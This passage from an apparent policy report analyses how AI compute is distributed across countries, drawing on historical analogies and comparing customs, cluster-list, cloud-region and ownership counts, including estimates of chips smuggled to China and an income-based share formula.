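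Aluminium resembles AI compute more than steel does, because electricity is one of its main costs. A large smelter draws 500 megawatts or more, about as much as a large AI data centre, and runs day and night. Iceland has under 400,000 people and no bauxite, the ore that aluminium comes from, yet its three smelters make about 1% of the world's aluminium, roughly two tonnes a year for each inhabitant. The smelters are there because Iceland has cheap hydroelectric and geothermal power, and nearly all of the metal is exported. A forecast based on income would have greatly underestimated Iceland's output. Countries can also use cheap power to run data centres and export the computing, and several that host more compute than their income predicts have done so.

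### Nuclear power and supercomputers

The Soviet Union connected the first nuclear power station to a grid in 1954. About 25 countries had one by 1990 and about 30 have one now, partly because the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up. Several countries, including Italy, Lithuania and Germany, have closed their last reactor. The three largest producers have generated a little over half of the world's nuclear electricity since 1990. They were the United States, France and the Soviet Union in 1990, and are now the United States, China and France.

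Nuclear power stopped spreading only partly because of its price. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed common conditions for sales. Accidents and public opposition also deterred governments that could have bought reactors, and it is unclear whether AI data centres will face resistance on that scale. Export rules therefore explain only part of the plateau at 30 countries, and that plateau is not enough reason to expect a similar one from American chip controls.

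Supercomputers have better data. The Top500 list has ranked the 500 most powerful known machines twice a year since 1993. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) adds up the listed capacity of each of 56 countries. The number of countries on the list rose sharply until the mid-2010s, but this barely affected concentration. The top 5% of countries had 58% of capacity in 1993 and 65% in 2023, when the top four countries had 74%. Five percent of 56 countries is fewer than three, so the 65% belongs to the United States and one or two others. If the 5% is instead a share of the countries listed at the time, it covered fewer countries in 1993, which would explain part of the seven-point rise.

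Bianchini and colleagues also measure inequality across all the countries in their data, with an index called the mean log deviation:

index = average over countries of ln(average capacity ÷ the country's capacity)

The inequality index is zero when all countries have the same capacity. If one country has 9 units and another has 1, the average is 5, and the index is (ln(5/9) + ln(5/1)) ÷ 2, or about 0.5. The index gives a lot of weight to countries with very little capacity, but it cannot include countries with none, because that would mean dividing by zero. A country that installs its first small machine can therefore raise measured inequality, even though it has narrowed the gap. The same problem will arise when the index is applied to AI compute, which many countries are only starting to acquire.

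The list has three other weaknesses as a guide. It covers only the top 500 machines, so it leaves out small holdings and makes ownership look more concentrated than a full count would. Entry is voluntary, and Chinese operators in particular leave machines out. In June 2025 China had 9% of the listed systems but only 2% of their capacity, which the World Bank considers a likely underestimate. The buyers have also changed. Governments and universities used to buy most supercomputers for research, but Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Britain, Germany and Japan have long been strong in state-funded supercomputing but have only marginal shares of AI supercomputers. The list reflects decades of science budgets, so it will overestimate what such countries hold now.

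### Horowitz on cost and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that two requirements account for most of the difference between military innovations that spread to many states and those that spread to few. The first is the money an innovation takes, and the second is organisational change, meaning how far an armed force must alter its structure, training and idea of its main task. States that cannot meet both requirements look for an alternative.

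Aircraft carriers are very expensive, and launching and recovering aircraft while coordinating with the rest of a fleet is so difficult that the Soviet Union failed after decades of trying. Most navies instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require less reorganisation. They became cheaper to acquire as knowledge spread, but many states that could have built them chose to rely on an alliance with the United States. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a lot of reorganisation. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

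Frontier AI compute has most in common with nuclear weapons in this scheme, because it costs billions but does not require the buyer to rebuild an institution around it. Many states that could afford a large data centre may likewise choose to rent capacity from an ally's companies. An important difference is that a state can invest gradually in a nuclear programme and still end up with something that matters, as Horowitz points out, while a state that bought its AI chips over ten years would mostly own obsolete ones.

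Fast obsolescence does help newcomers in one way, and Horowitz gives an example. The British battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made all earlier battleships outdated, including Britain's own large fleet. Germany could then gain ground because it had no old fleet to replace or abandon. An early lead in AI chips is similarly short-lived unless the leader keeps buying.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) and described two possible outcomes. If the computing needed for advanced AI became too expensive for most companies and countries, AI would spread slowly and favour those already ahead. If commercial demand drove AI and costs fell, it would spread fast, as railways did in the nineteenth century when merchants wanted to move goods. Leading systems have since become expensive, as in the first case.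 Horowitz also expected that a trained model would need much less computing power to run than to train. This is true of each answer, but users now request so many that countries have a reason to want compute even if they never train a frontier model.

The theory explains how many states adopt a technology, but forecasting AI compute also requires estimating how much each state will have. For example, France and the United States both have nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, but France has one and the United States has eleven.

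### Ding on wide use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from using a general-purpose technology widely across its economy than from leading in its production. Ding and Dafoe support this with the example of electricity, where most of the gains came from redesigning factories around small motors. The redesign required storage, machine tools and engineers who knew how to use them. They also report evidence that the United States got more productivity out of computers than its industrial rivals did, partly because its universities adapted faster to the demand for computing skills.

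For their military case, Ding and Dafoe compare Russia with Britain. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures, the disruption of an enemy's signals, in 1904. But Russia had few electrical firms and engineers, and its military could not adopt the many other uses of electricity that Britain's forces did. This fits their industrial dependency hypothesis, which holds that armed forces benefit from a general-purpose technology in proportion to the civilian industry they can draw on. To check whether Russia was slow to adopt all technologies, they also examine its adoption of submarines, a much narrower technology.

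Horowitz's fast scenario implies that commercially driven AI would narrow the gap between leading and lagging powers. Ding and Dafoe disagree on this point because a technology spreads slowly through an economy and its spread depends on skills, so laggards do not necessarily catch up even when they can buy the equipment. CHAT partly supports them, since Comin and Mestieri's estimates show new technologies arriving sooner in poor countries without a matching rise in how heavily those countries use them.

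If Ding is right, the countries that hold the most chips may not be the ones that benefit most from AI. A country with few data centres but many firms that use AI through the cloud could gain more than a country that hosts large data centres for foreign customers. However, Ding's argument is little help in predicting where the chips will be. It could also be less true of AI than of electricity if holding compute brings its own advantages, such as priority when chips are short.

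### Railways on foreign soil

A count of railway track by country would include foreign-controlled lines in the totals for Argentina and China. Before the First World War, Argentina had one of the longest railway networks in the world, but British companies owned most of it. They raised the money in London and took the profits there. The Argentine government bought the main lines only in 1948. Foreign control went further in Manchuria, where Russia built the Chinese Eastern Railway across Chinese territory around 1900 and ran the land beside the track with its own officials and guards. Japan took over the southern branch after defeating Russia in 1905.

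A count of chips by location also doesn't show who controls them, because an American cloud company may own every chip in a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil and rent them to customers anywhere. The host government can still tax and regulate the data centre, as Argentina did with its British-owned railways before it bought them. But rails last for decades, so Argentina could keep running trains with what it had bought, whereas a seized data centre would lose value within a few years unless someone agreed to sell the state replacement chips.

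A country can also own hardware abroad without losing control of it. Estonia keeps a backup of its government data in a Luxembourg data centre, on hardware that Estonia owns. An agreement gives the site the same rights as an embassy. The arrangement depends on Luxembourg's consent and covers a small facility, so it is a poor model for a country's whole supply of compute.

### Is AI compute like electricity?

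Many people describe AI as the new electricity, and some conclude that every country will eventually have its own compute, just as every country has its own power stations. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

- AI is a general-purpose technology, so most industries in every country will come to use it.
- Industries that use AI need compute, and they need more of it the more they use AI.
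- A country has to have the equipment on its own territory in order to use it.
- Where equipment must be local, it spreads to nearly all countries, in amounts that depend mainly on income.

The premise that AI is a general-purpose technology is plausible, and the link between AI use and compute is broadly sound. More efficient models need less compute per task, but so far demand has grown faster than efficiency. The history of electricity and telephones supports the last premise well.

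The argument's weak point is its claim that the equipment must be local. Electricity is hard to send far, and only about 3% of what the world generates crosses a border, but a data centre's output is text, images or code, which travel by cable at little cost. If the equipment need not be local, the argument shows only that AI *use* will spread to every country.

Supporters of the comparison can reply that network delay, privacy law and fear of foreign surveillance will keep much of the work in each user's own country, and that governments will not accept dependence on another state's data centres. These are good reasons to expect some local compute almost everywhere, but they apply to only part of the demand. For example, someone who waits an hour for an AI agent to finish a task will not notice a delay of a fifth of a second.

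Income still matters for remote use of compute. High-income countries bought 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries almost nothing, according to the World Bank. The amount of compute people in a country use could therefore follow income closely even if the number of chips located there does not.

### What each group predicts

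If AI compute spreads as the networks did, it will reach nearly every country, holdings per head will rise with income, and the American share will fall steeply as others catch up. The fall could be slow, since the American share of telephones took about 75 years to drop from 65% to 25%. The income elasticity of holdings per head could also be high. By the World Bank's figures, average income in the United States is around 200 times that of low-income countries, so a 20,000-fold gap in servers per head implies an elasticity of ln(20,000) ÷ ln(200), or nearly 2. This is a rough guide at best, because it uses only two points and servers are not AI chips.

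If AI compute spreads as heavy industrial plant did, a smaller group of perhaps 40 to 70 countries would hold it, with large amounts in places that have cheap power, easy permits or a government willing to pay. A country's income would predict its holdings poorly, and a few small countries would hold far more than their size suggests. The leader could also change, as it did in steel and aluminium, if a state with plenty of power and capital decided to build on a huge scale. China has both, but export controls limit the chips it can buy, and it faced no comparable barrier when it built smelters.

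If AI compute spreads as the restricted technologies did, between 30 and 60 countries would hold significant amounts of it, and the top two or three would keep well over half for decades. Access would depend on both money and the consent of a few supplier states. The history of supercomputers also suggests that more countries can join without reducing the leaders' share, because the leaders buy the newest machines faster than newcomers arrive.

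Different kinds of AI work resemble different groups of past technologies. Training a frontier model needs one very expensive site and the newest chips, so nuclear power and supercomputers are the best guides to who will do it. Long tasks for AI agents can run wherever power is cheap, like aluminium smelting. Voice assistants, factory robots and government records need chips nearby, so the networks are a reasonable comparison. The mix of work is changing, and companies rarely publish how they divide their chips, so a forecaster cannot average the groups with fixed weights.

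It is practical to use the networks for a baseline, because only they have long records for many countries from which to estimate an elasticity. Judging by the other two groups, this baseline will probably underestimate the compute held by the United States and by hosts with cheap power, and overestimate the compute held by countries that cannot get export licences and by middle-income countries that can rent what they need.

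## Counting the AI compute each country has

A forecast of how much AI compute each country holds needs a count to check it against, and the count depends on what "holds" means. Like Argentina's British-owned railways, a data centre can be in one country and belong to a company from another. It can also serve customers in a third, so one chip can belong in the totals of three countries. Analysts estimate these totals in several ways, and each leaves out a different part of the world's chips.

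### Hosted, owned and used compute

Hosted compute is the capacity of the AI chips installed on a country's territory, whoever owns them. Owned compute is the capacity of the chips that belong to the country's state or to companies with their headquarters there, wherever the chips are. Used compute is the capacity on which its people and firms run their work, again wherever the chips are. For any country:

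hosted = total H100e of the chips installed in the country

owned = total H100e of the chips whose owner is the state or has its headquarters in the country

used = total, over all chips in the world, of (H100e of the chip × share of its time that goes to work for the country's people and firms)

Each chip is in one country, so the hosted totals of all countries add up to the world total. The owned totals do too, if each chip has one owner. The used totals add up to less, because chips are sometimes idle.

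The owner of AI compute can be hard to identify. Outside investors or a property developer may own part of a data centre together with the technology company that runs it, as will happen at Hyperion, a large site that Meta is developing. Epoch AI credits the chips at such sites to the technology company, because its data on chip owners are meant to show who controls the chips and not for financial analysis.

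Counting compute by who uses it is harder still. When someone in Brazil asks ChatGPT a question, OpenAI rents the chip and decides what it runs, but the person in Brazil gets the answer. Counting the company that rents the chip (the tenant) suits questions about control, while counting the final customer suits questions about who benefits. The two rules can give very different results, since ChatGPT's tenant is American but much of its traffic comes from middle-income countries.

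### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contains 20,000 H100e of Nvidia chips. A Singaporean company owns the chips and rents all of them to a Chinese company, which uses them to train models that it sells in China. The 20,000 H100e then count only towards Malaysia's hosted compute, Singapore's owned compute and China's used compute.

Each government also has a different kind of power over the site. Malaysia can inspect it, tax it or cut off its electricity. Singapore can give orders to the owner, and China can regulate the tenant and its models. The 20,000 H100e don't count toward the United States in any total, but the US government can make the sale of replacement chips conditional on how the owner uses the existing ones.

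In 2025 Malaysia's government was checking media reports that a Chinese company had built AI models on Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centres, according to Fortune (2025). As of April 2026, American export controls generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips abroad. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that the United States introduced licensing requirements on 16 November 2026 for chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries.

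Hosting and ownership differ throughout the supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a position in each. Switzerland has nine positions through its companies but only one through operations on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four through operations on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to show that the government has control.

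### Territory, cloud provider and chip vendor

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute, uses a related typology. It classifies compute by the territory it is on, the cloud provider's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality. Territory corresponds to hosted compute, and the provider's nationality corresponds to owned compute. The typology adds the vendor's nationality, which matters because chips wear out or become obsolete and the vendor's government can block the delivery of replacements. It does not classify compute by who uses it.

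Under the typology, the data centre in Johor is Malaysian by territory, Singaporean by provider and American by vendor. A data centre in France that belongs to the French company OVHcloud and runs on Nvidia chips is French by territory and provider, and American by vendor. Only the United States comes close to controlling all its compute on all three levels. China's compute is Chinese by territory and mostly by provider, but many of its chips are American designs.

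AI compute is more concentrated by vendor than on any other measure. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all American, and Huawei's output is small compared with theirs. Almost every country outside China therefore relies mainly on American vendors, so counting compute by vendor is more useful for judging dependence on the United States than for telling countries apart.

### Customs records

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, and most data centres are elsewhere, so nearly every chip crosses a border on its way to use. Customs offices record the crossing, which gives analysts a way to estimate hosted compute:

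compute that stays in a country = compute imported + compute made there − compute exported

An open database from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Its October 2026 estimate puts 72% of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

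The differences are larger per person. The United States has about 340 million people, China 1.4 billion and the rest of the world about 6.4 billion. Based on these shares, the United States hosts about 30 times as much compute per person as China and about 75 times as much as the rest of the world. Despite restrictions on its purchases, China hosts about two and a half times as much per person as the rest of the world.

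Customs records cover nearly all countries and don't depend on what companies choose to publish, but officials designed the product codes long before anyone wanted to count AI chips. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) point out that most international trade data are available only for broad categories, such as integrated circuits, which include both AI chips and other chips. The United States has a narrower code for GPUs, but the imports recorded under it are far below what Nvidia's production at TSMC would suggest, probably because most GPUs arrive already inside servers or graphics cards.

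An analyst therefore has to count servers as well as chips, and can use price to help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. In October 2026 Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million, or some $400,000 each, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). An ordinary server costs a small fraction of that. But prices also vary with the generation of chip, the memory and the buyer's bargaining power, so converting dollars into H100e adds further error.

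A country's hosted compute also looks too large if it imports servers and sends them on without recording all the exports. Since 2025 Malaysia has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, partly because of this traffic. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A count that relied on Malaysia's export figures would wrongly place in Malaysia up to $3.2 billion of servers that had gone to China.

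That error matters more for Malaysia than for China. In the largest alleged smuggling case that Epoch AI has collected, servers worth $2.5 billion contained about 141,000 H100e. At the same ratio, $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100e, which is less than 1% of the world total but probably a large part of Malaysia's apparent total. Customs-based estimates are therefore least reliable for trading hubs such as Malaysia and probably Singapore.

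### Lists of AI clusters

Analysts can also look for the data centres themselves. Pilz and colleagues compiled a list of 500 AI supercomputers from public reports and company announcements, then added up their performance by country. As of March 2025, 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The list covers an estimated 10 to 20% of global AI supercomputer performance.

Such a small sample can still give accurate shares if the chance of finding a system is the same everywhere. If it isn't, the shares shift quickly. Suppose the list contains 15% of the compute in the United States and in most countries but only 10% of the compute in China, where operators publish less. Dividing each country's observed share by its coverage gives the following:

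United States: 75 ÷ 0.15 = 500

China: 15 ÷ 0.10 = 150

All others: 10 ÷ 0.15 = 67

China's true share would then be 150 ÷ 717, or about 21%, and the American share would be about 70%. Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

Customs records put China's share at 10%, not 15% or more. Timing explains part of the difference. The world's AI compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so roughly three-quarters of the compute that existed in October 2026 was added after March 2025, and China has found it harder to buy chips since then. The cluster list is better treated as an estimate for early 2025 than as a competing estimate for late 2026.

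Counting data centres site by site is useful to regulators because it shows where a frontier model could be trained. It gives each site's address, operator and size, none of which customs data contain. Analysts can also estimate the capacity of single sites in countries that publish little. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

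*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), finds that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than one campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that this campus had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, a little over 2% of all the AI compute sold. The Carnegie paper puts the EU's share of hosted compute at under 5% in 2025 and the American share at around 75%. It finds no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

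A country with "no major publicly known" AI compute may still have some. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna has nearly 14,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which came out in 2020 and do about a third as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. That would be about 4,400 H100e, which is a lot for Italian researchers but a tiny share of the world total. A forecaster who recorded Italy's compute as zero would be treating it like a country with no AI chips.

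### Surveys of cloud regions

The Oxford researchers and the OECD make a simpler count, using the lists that cloud companies publish of the chip types available in each of their regions. These lists show which countries have AI chips that the public can rent. The Oxford team examined nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe and found AI data centres in about 32 countries, roughly one in six. That is fewer than the 39 economies in the OECD's pilot study, which also counted regions without AI chips.

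*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) used an earlier survey to sort countries into three groups. Countries in the "Compute North" host chips suitable for developing advanced AI. Those in the "Compute South" host chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Deserts" host no public cloud AI compute at all.

The surveys are the best source on which countries have any compute, because cloud companies have a commercial reason to advertise every region. They do not count chips, so they cannot be used to estimate each country's share. They also leave out compute that is not for rent to the public. Meta is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, but it has no cloud business, so the surveys include none of its own chips. They also omit most private clusters, national research machines and military systems, so some of the other 160 or so countries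 may have AI chips in a university or ministry, though probably few.

### Counting by owner

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI compute by starting from the companies that sell the chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that the five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the leading hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

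Some chips are easy to assign to an owner. Google's TPUs count as Google's and Amazon's Trainium chips as Amazon's, and Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. It also assigns China the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls.

The rest of Nvidia's chips need more steps, which the Epoch AI methodology sets out:

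- Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.
- Financial analysts estimate how much of Nvidia's total revenue comes from each of them, for example 19% from Microsoft.
- Data centres bring in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue is 19 ÷ 0.88, or about 21%.
- Epoch AI compares the result with what each company says it spent on buildings and equipment, and adjusts the shares where the two do not fit. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13% for this reason.
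- It allocates Nvidia's chips in proportion to these shares, with a small correction because hyperscalers pay less per chip than other customers.

Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median. The method works well for a few very large buyers whose finances are public but badly for everyone else, so the estimates have a large category called "Other". About 24% of the world's compute remains after counting the five hyperscalers and China. SpaceXAI had roughly 3% at the end of 2025, which leaves about a fifth for CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, and every other company, university and government in the world. That fifth includes the compute that France, Japan and Saudi Arabia own, but the estimates don't give separate figures for each country.

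The estimates have other gaps. Epoch AI counts a chip when the vendor books the sale, often on delivery to a server assembler, so some of the chips it counts are weeks or months away from use. Huawei is the only Chinese designer it tracks, so chips from smaller ones such as Cambricon are missing. It also does not estimate where the chips are, because hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad. American firms, including SpaceXAI, own at least 74% of the world's compute, and the United States hosts about 72%, but the two figures are close partly by coincidence because their dates and methods differ.

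China's share also depends on the unit. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the same Epoch AI data give China about 11% of the world's AI compute when measured in gigawatts of power rather than H100e. The chips that Chinese companies own must therefore do about half as much arithmetic per watt as the world average. H100e is the better unit for measuring what the chips can do, while gigawatts are more useful for measuring how much electricity and construction China has already committed.

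### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's ownership figure for China leaves out chips that reached the country in breach of export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e for these chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate of smuggled compute combines two separate calculations. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. It then lowers that total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and raises it to account for undiscovered cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second estimates the size of the grey market inside China and gives about 700,000. Both calculations cover the same chips, so they should agree, and their ranges overlap widely. The largest unknown is the proportion of smuggling that investigators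 detect. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% but allows a range of about 10% to 80%, using tax evasion and corporate fraud as guides.

Counting smuggled chips moves them from "Other" to China but does not change the world total, because they are already included in Nvidia's sales. Chinese companies have about 1.1 million H100e of legally bought and domestically made chips, out of about 20 million H100e worldwide, which gives the following shares.

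| Smuggled compute | China's total | China's share of the world | Smuggled part of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 million H100e | 5.5% | 0% |
| 290,000 H100e | 1.4 million | 7% | 21% |
| 660,000 H100e | 1.8 million | 9% | 38% |
| 1.6 million H100e | 2.7 million | 13.5% | 59% |

In the median estimate, smuggling raises China's share by more than half, but its total is still smaller than Google's. Earlier estimates are similar. In April 2025, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100e, partly by projecting forward a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's model also uses the 2024 estimate, so the three are not independent.

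A check that did not start from chip sales would be more convincing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* presents two counts. One adds up the chips China has obtained from every source, and the other estimates the compute China would need to train its models and serve their users. If the estimated need were far above the known supply, that would be evidence that the first count had missed some chips.

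The customs-based 10% may already include some of the smuggled chips, because China's import records contain servers from Malaysia that Malaysia never recorded as exports. Adding the 660,000 H100e to that 10% could therefore count some chips twice. Smuggled chips in the customs records may also help explain why those records give China about 10% when the ownership data give just over 5%.

### Who uses the chips

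No one has published a count of used compute by country. The closest figures are estimates for five leading AI developers, all American companies or parts of one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It converts the 1.9 gigawatts of computing power that OpenAI said it had into chips, using the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is more than 1 million.

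OpenAI and Anthropic each own at most a trivial part of the compute they use. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supply most of OpenAI's chips, and Amazon and Google supply most of Anthropic's. Counting this compute by user or by owner gives the same national total, because the companies and their suppliers are all American. For most other countries, the two counts differ greatly. For example, a Kenyan start-up that rents American-owned chips in Ireland adds to the compute Kenya uses, but not to the compute it hosts or owns.

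OpenAI and Anthropic together used around 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Companies such as Meta and Google use a lot of it to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and they do not publish how much. Even a perfect count of the developers' chips would therefore cover only a minority of the compute in use.

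These estimates also depend on which chips Epoch AI counts as a company's own. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that Epoch AI does not count as OpenAI's, and these could be equivalent to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity. Epoch AI does count the chips that cloud companies use when they sell access to Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them.

### Income groups and the countries in between

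According to World Bank figures, high-income countries, including the United States, host 91% of secure internet servers and bought 84% of American cloud exports, a partial measure of use.

The customs-based shares allow a rough comparison for AI chips. High-income countries have at least 72%, the American share, and at most 90%, because China has 10% and is an upper-middle-income country. The remaining 18% is split among the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the rich Gulf states, as well as India, Brazil, Malaysia and all of Africa. If, as a guess, the EU has 4% and the other high-income countries together have another 6%, about 8% is left for the more than 60% of the world's people who live in middle- and low-income countries other than China.

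When a country has a small share of the world total, as Britain, Germany and Japan do, a difference of one percentage point can double or halve the estimate. Any figure below about 2% gives forecasters a range at best. The ranking of the smaller countries is less certain than the gap between all of them and the United States.

### The counts side by side

| Count | Date | What it measures | United States | China | Everywhere else |
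|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records (Epoch AI) | 2022 to October 2026 | Hosted | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Cluster list (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | Hosted, from 10–20% of the world total | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Cloud regions (Oxford) | Published 2025 | Hosted and for public rent | Present | Present | About 30 countries |
| Chip owners (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | Owned | At least 71% | Just over 5% | Up to 24% |
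| Chip owners, with smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | Owned | At least 71% | About 9% (7–13.5%) | Up to 20% |
| Chip owners, in gigawatts (Europe 2031) | End of 2025 | Owned | n/a | About 11% | n/a |

The customs-based shares are the best choice for testing a forecast based on income. They measure the equipment in a country, as most of the historical series on telephones and electricity do, and they cover almost the whole stock. If a country has a small customs figure and is absent from the cloud-region surveys, the equipment counted may have been re-exported. Estimates for trading hubs need a wide margin of error. For China, a range of 7 to 14% is better than a single number.

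A government writing rules for data centres on its territory should also start from hosted compute, but it needs the cluster lists too, because inspectors have to visit particular buildings. Working out which companies a state can give orders to requires the ownership data, plus the vendor's nationality if the worry is a cut in supply.

Sovereign AI programmes are the hardest to judge, because a government that wants control usually wants chips that it both hosts and owns. The hosted and owned totals aren't enough to calculate how many chips are both. For example, Malaysia could host 500,000 H100e and Malaysian firms could own 50,000, even if none of the Malaysian-owned chips were in Malaysia. For now, the only reliable way to count the chips a country both hosts and owns is to check who owns the chips in each of its data centres.

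## Working out what income predicts and checking it against the count

The history of earlier technologies supports two forecasts about AI compute. Adoption lags give a rough date for its arrival in a country, and an income elasticity gives the share of the world total that the country should then hold. The dates are too vague to test, but the predicted shares are precise enough to check, and they are far too low for the United States and far too high for other rich countries.

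### When AI compute should arrive

Comin and Mestieri regressed the logarithm of the adoption lag on the year a technology was invented, separately for the 17 Western countries and for the rest:

West: ln(lag) = 3.60 − 0.0076 × (invention year − 1820)

Elsewhere: ln(lag) = 4.37 − 0.0106 × (invention year − 1820)

AI compute has no agreed invention year, but two candidates are 2012 and 2017. In 2012 a neural network trained on two Nvidia gaming GPUs won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers began to buy GPUs for AI. In 2017 Nvidia released the V100, its first GPU with circuits designed specifically for AI arithmetic. For 2012, the fitted lag outside the West is e^(4.37 − 0.0106 × 192), or 10.3 years. The table gives the other results, calculated the same way, with a range explained in the next paragraph.

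| Invention year | West: lag | West: arrival (range) | Elsewhere: lag | Elsewhere: arrival (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8.5 years | 2020–21 (2016–2029) | 10.3 years | 2022 (2017–2033) |
| 2017 | 8.2 years | 2025 (2021–2033) | 9.8 years | 2027 (2022–2037) |

The ranges are wide because the invention year explains only 27% of the variation in lags in the West and 41% elsewhere. The middle 80% of estimated lags are between 8 and 82 years. If their logarithms follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is ln(82 ÷ 8) ÷ 2.56, or about 0.9. The regression for all countries together explains 40% of the variance, which leaves a residual standard deviation of 0.9 × √0.6, or about 0.7. Since e^0.7 is about 2, roughly one lag in three will be less than half or more than twice the fitted value.

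Choosing 2017 instead of 2012 shortens the lags by less than a year but makes the arrival dates four or five years later. The regressions also extrapolate far beyond their data, because the newest technology they include is the internet, from 1983. If AI compute spreads unusually fast or slowly, it will probably do so everywhere at once, so the errors for different countries will not cancel out.

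With errors of this size, about 125 of the world's roughly 195 countries should have had AI compute by 2025 if it was invented in 2012, and just under 80 if it was invented in 2017. The Oxford survey of cloud companies found AI chips that the public could rent in only about 32. This gap may overstate how slowly AI compute is spreading, because the survey leaves out chips that are not for rent, and a country with a single AI server in a university has arguably already adopted the technology.

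Looser definitions give much higher numbers. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) lists 218 countries and territories that imported processor chips in 2023, although that customs code also covers ordinary processors. Depending on the definition, AI compute has arrived either much later or much earlier than the regressions predict. The fairest test would be to count the countries that have at least one AI chip, but nobody has done this.

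### The formula for shares

To forecast how much compute a country holds, suppose that compute per head rises with income per head at a constant elasticity, *e*:

compute per head = *k* × (GDP per head)^*e*

The constant *k* is the same for every country. Multiplying both sides by population gives the country's total. Since population is GDP divided by GDP per head, this becomes:

country's compute = *k* × GDP × (GDP per head)^(*e* − 1)

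Dividing by the sum for all countries removes *k*:

country's share = GDP × (GDP per head)^(*e* − 1) ÷ sum of the same product over all countries

At an elasticity of 1, the last factor disappears and each country's share of compute equals its share of world GDP. Higher elasticities move compute from poorer countries to richer ones.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that in 2026 the United States has a GDP of $32.6 trillion, or about $95,200 per head, and China $21.5 trillion, or about $15,400 per head. At an elasticity of 2, a country's predicted share of AI compute is proportional to its GDP multiplied by its GDP per head. With GDP in trillions of dollars and GDP per head in thousands, this product is 32.6 × 95.2, or about 3,100, for the United States and 21.5 × 15.4, or about 330, for China. The products of all countries add up to about 6,400, so the United States is predicted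 to have 49% of the world's AI compute and China 5%.

These figures use market exchange rates, which suit a product that buyers everywhere pay for in dollars. Adjusting for local prices would raise China's predicted share and lower the US share, because a dollar buys more in China.

The next table repeats the calculation for several elasticities, with the World Bank's definition of a high-income country.

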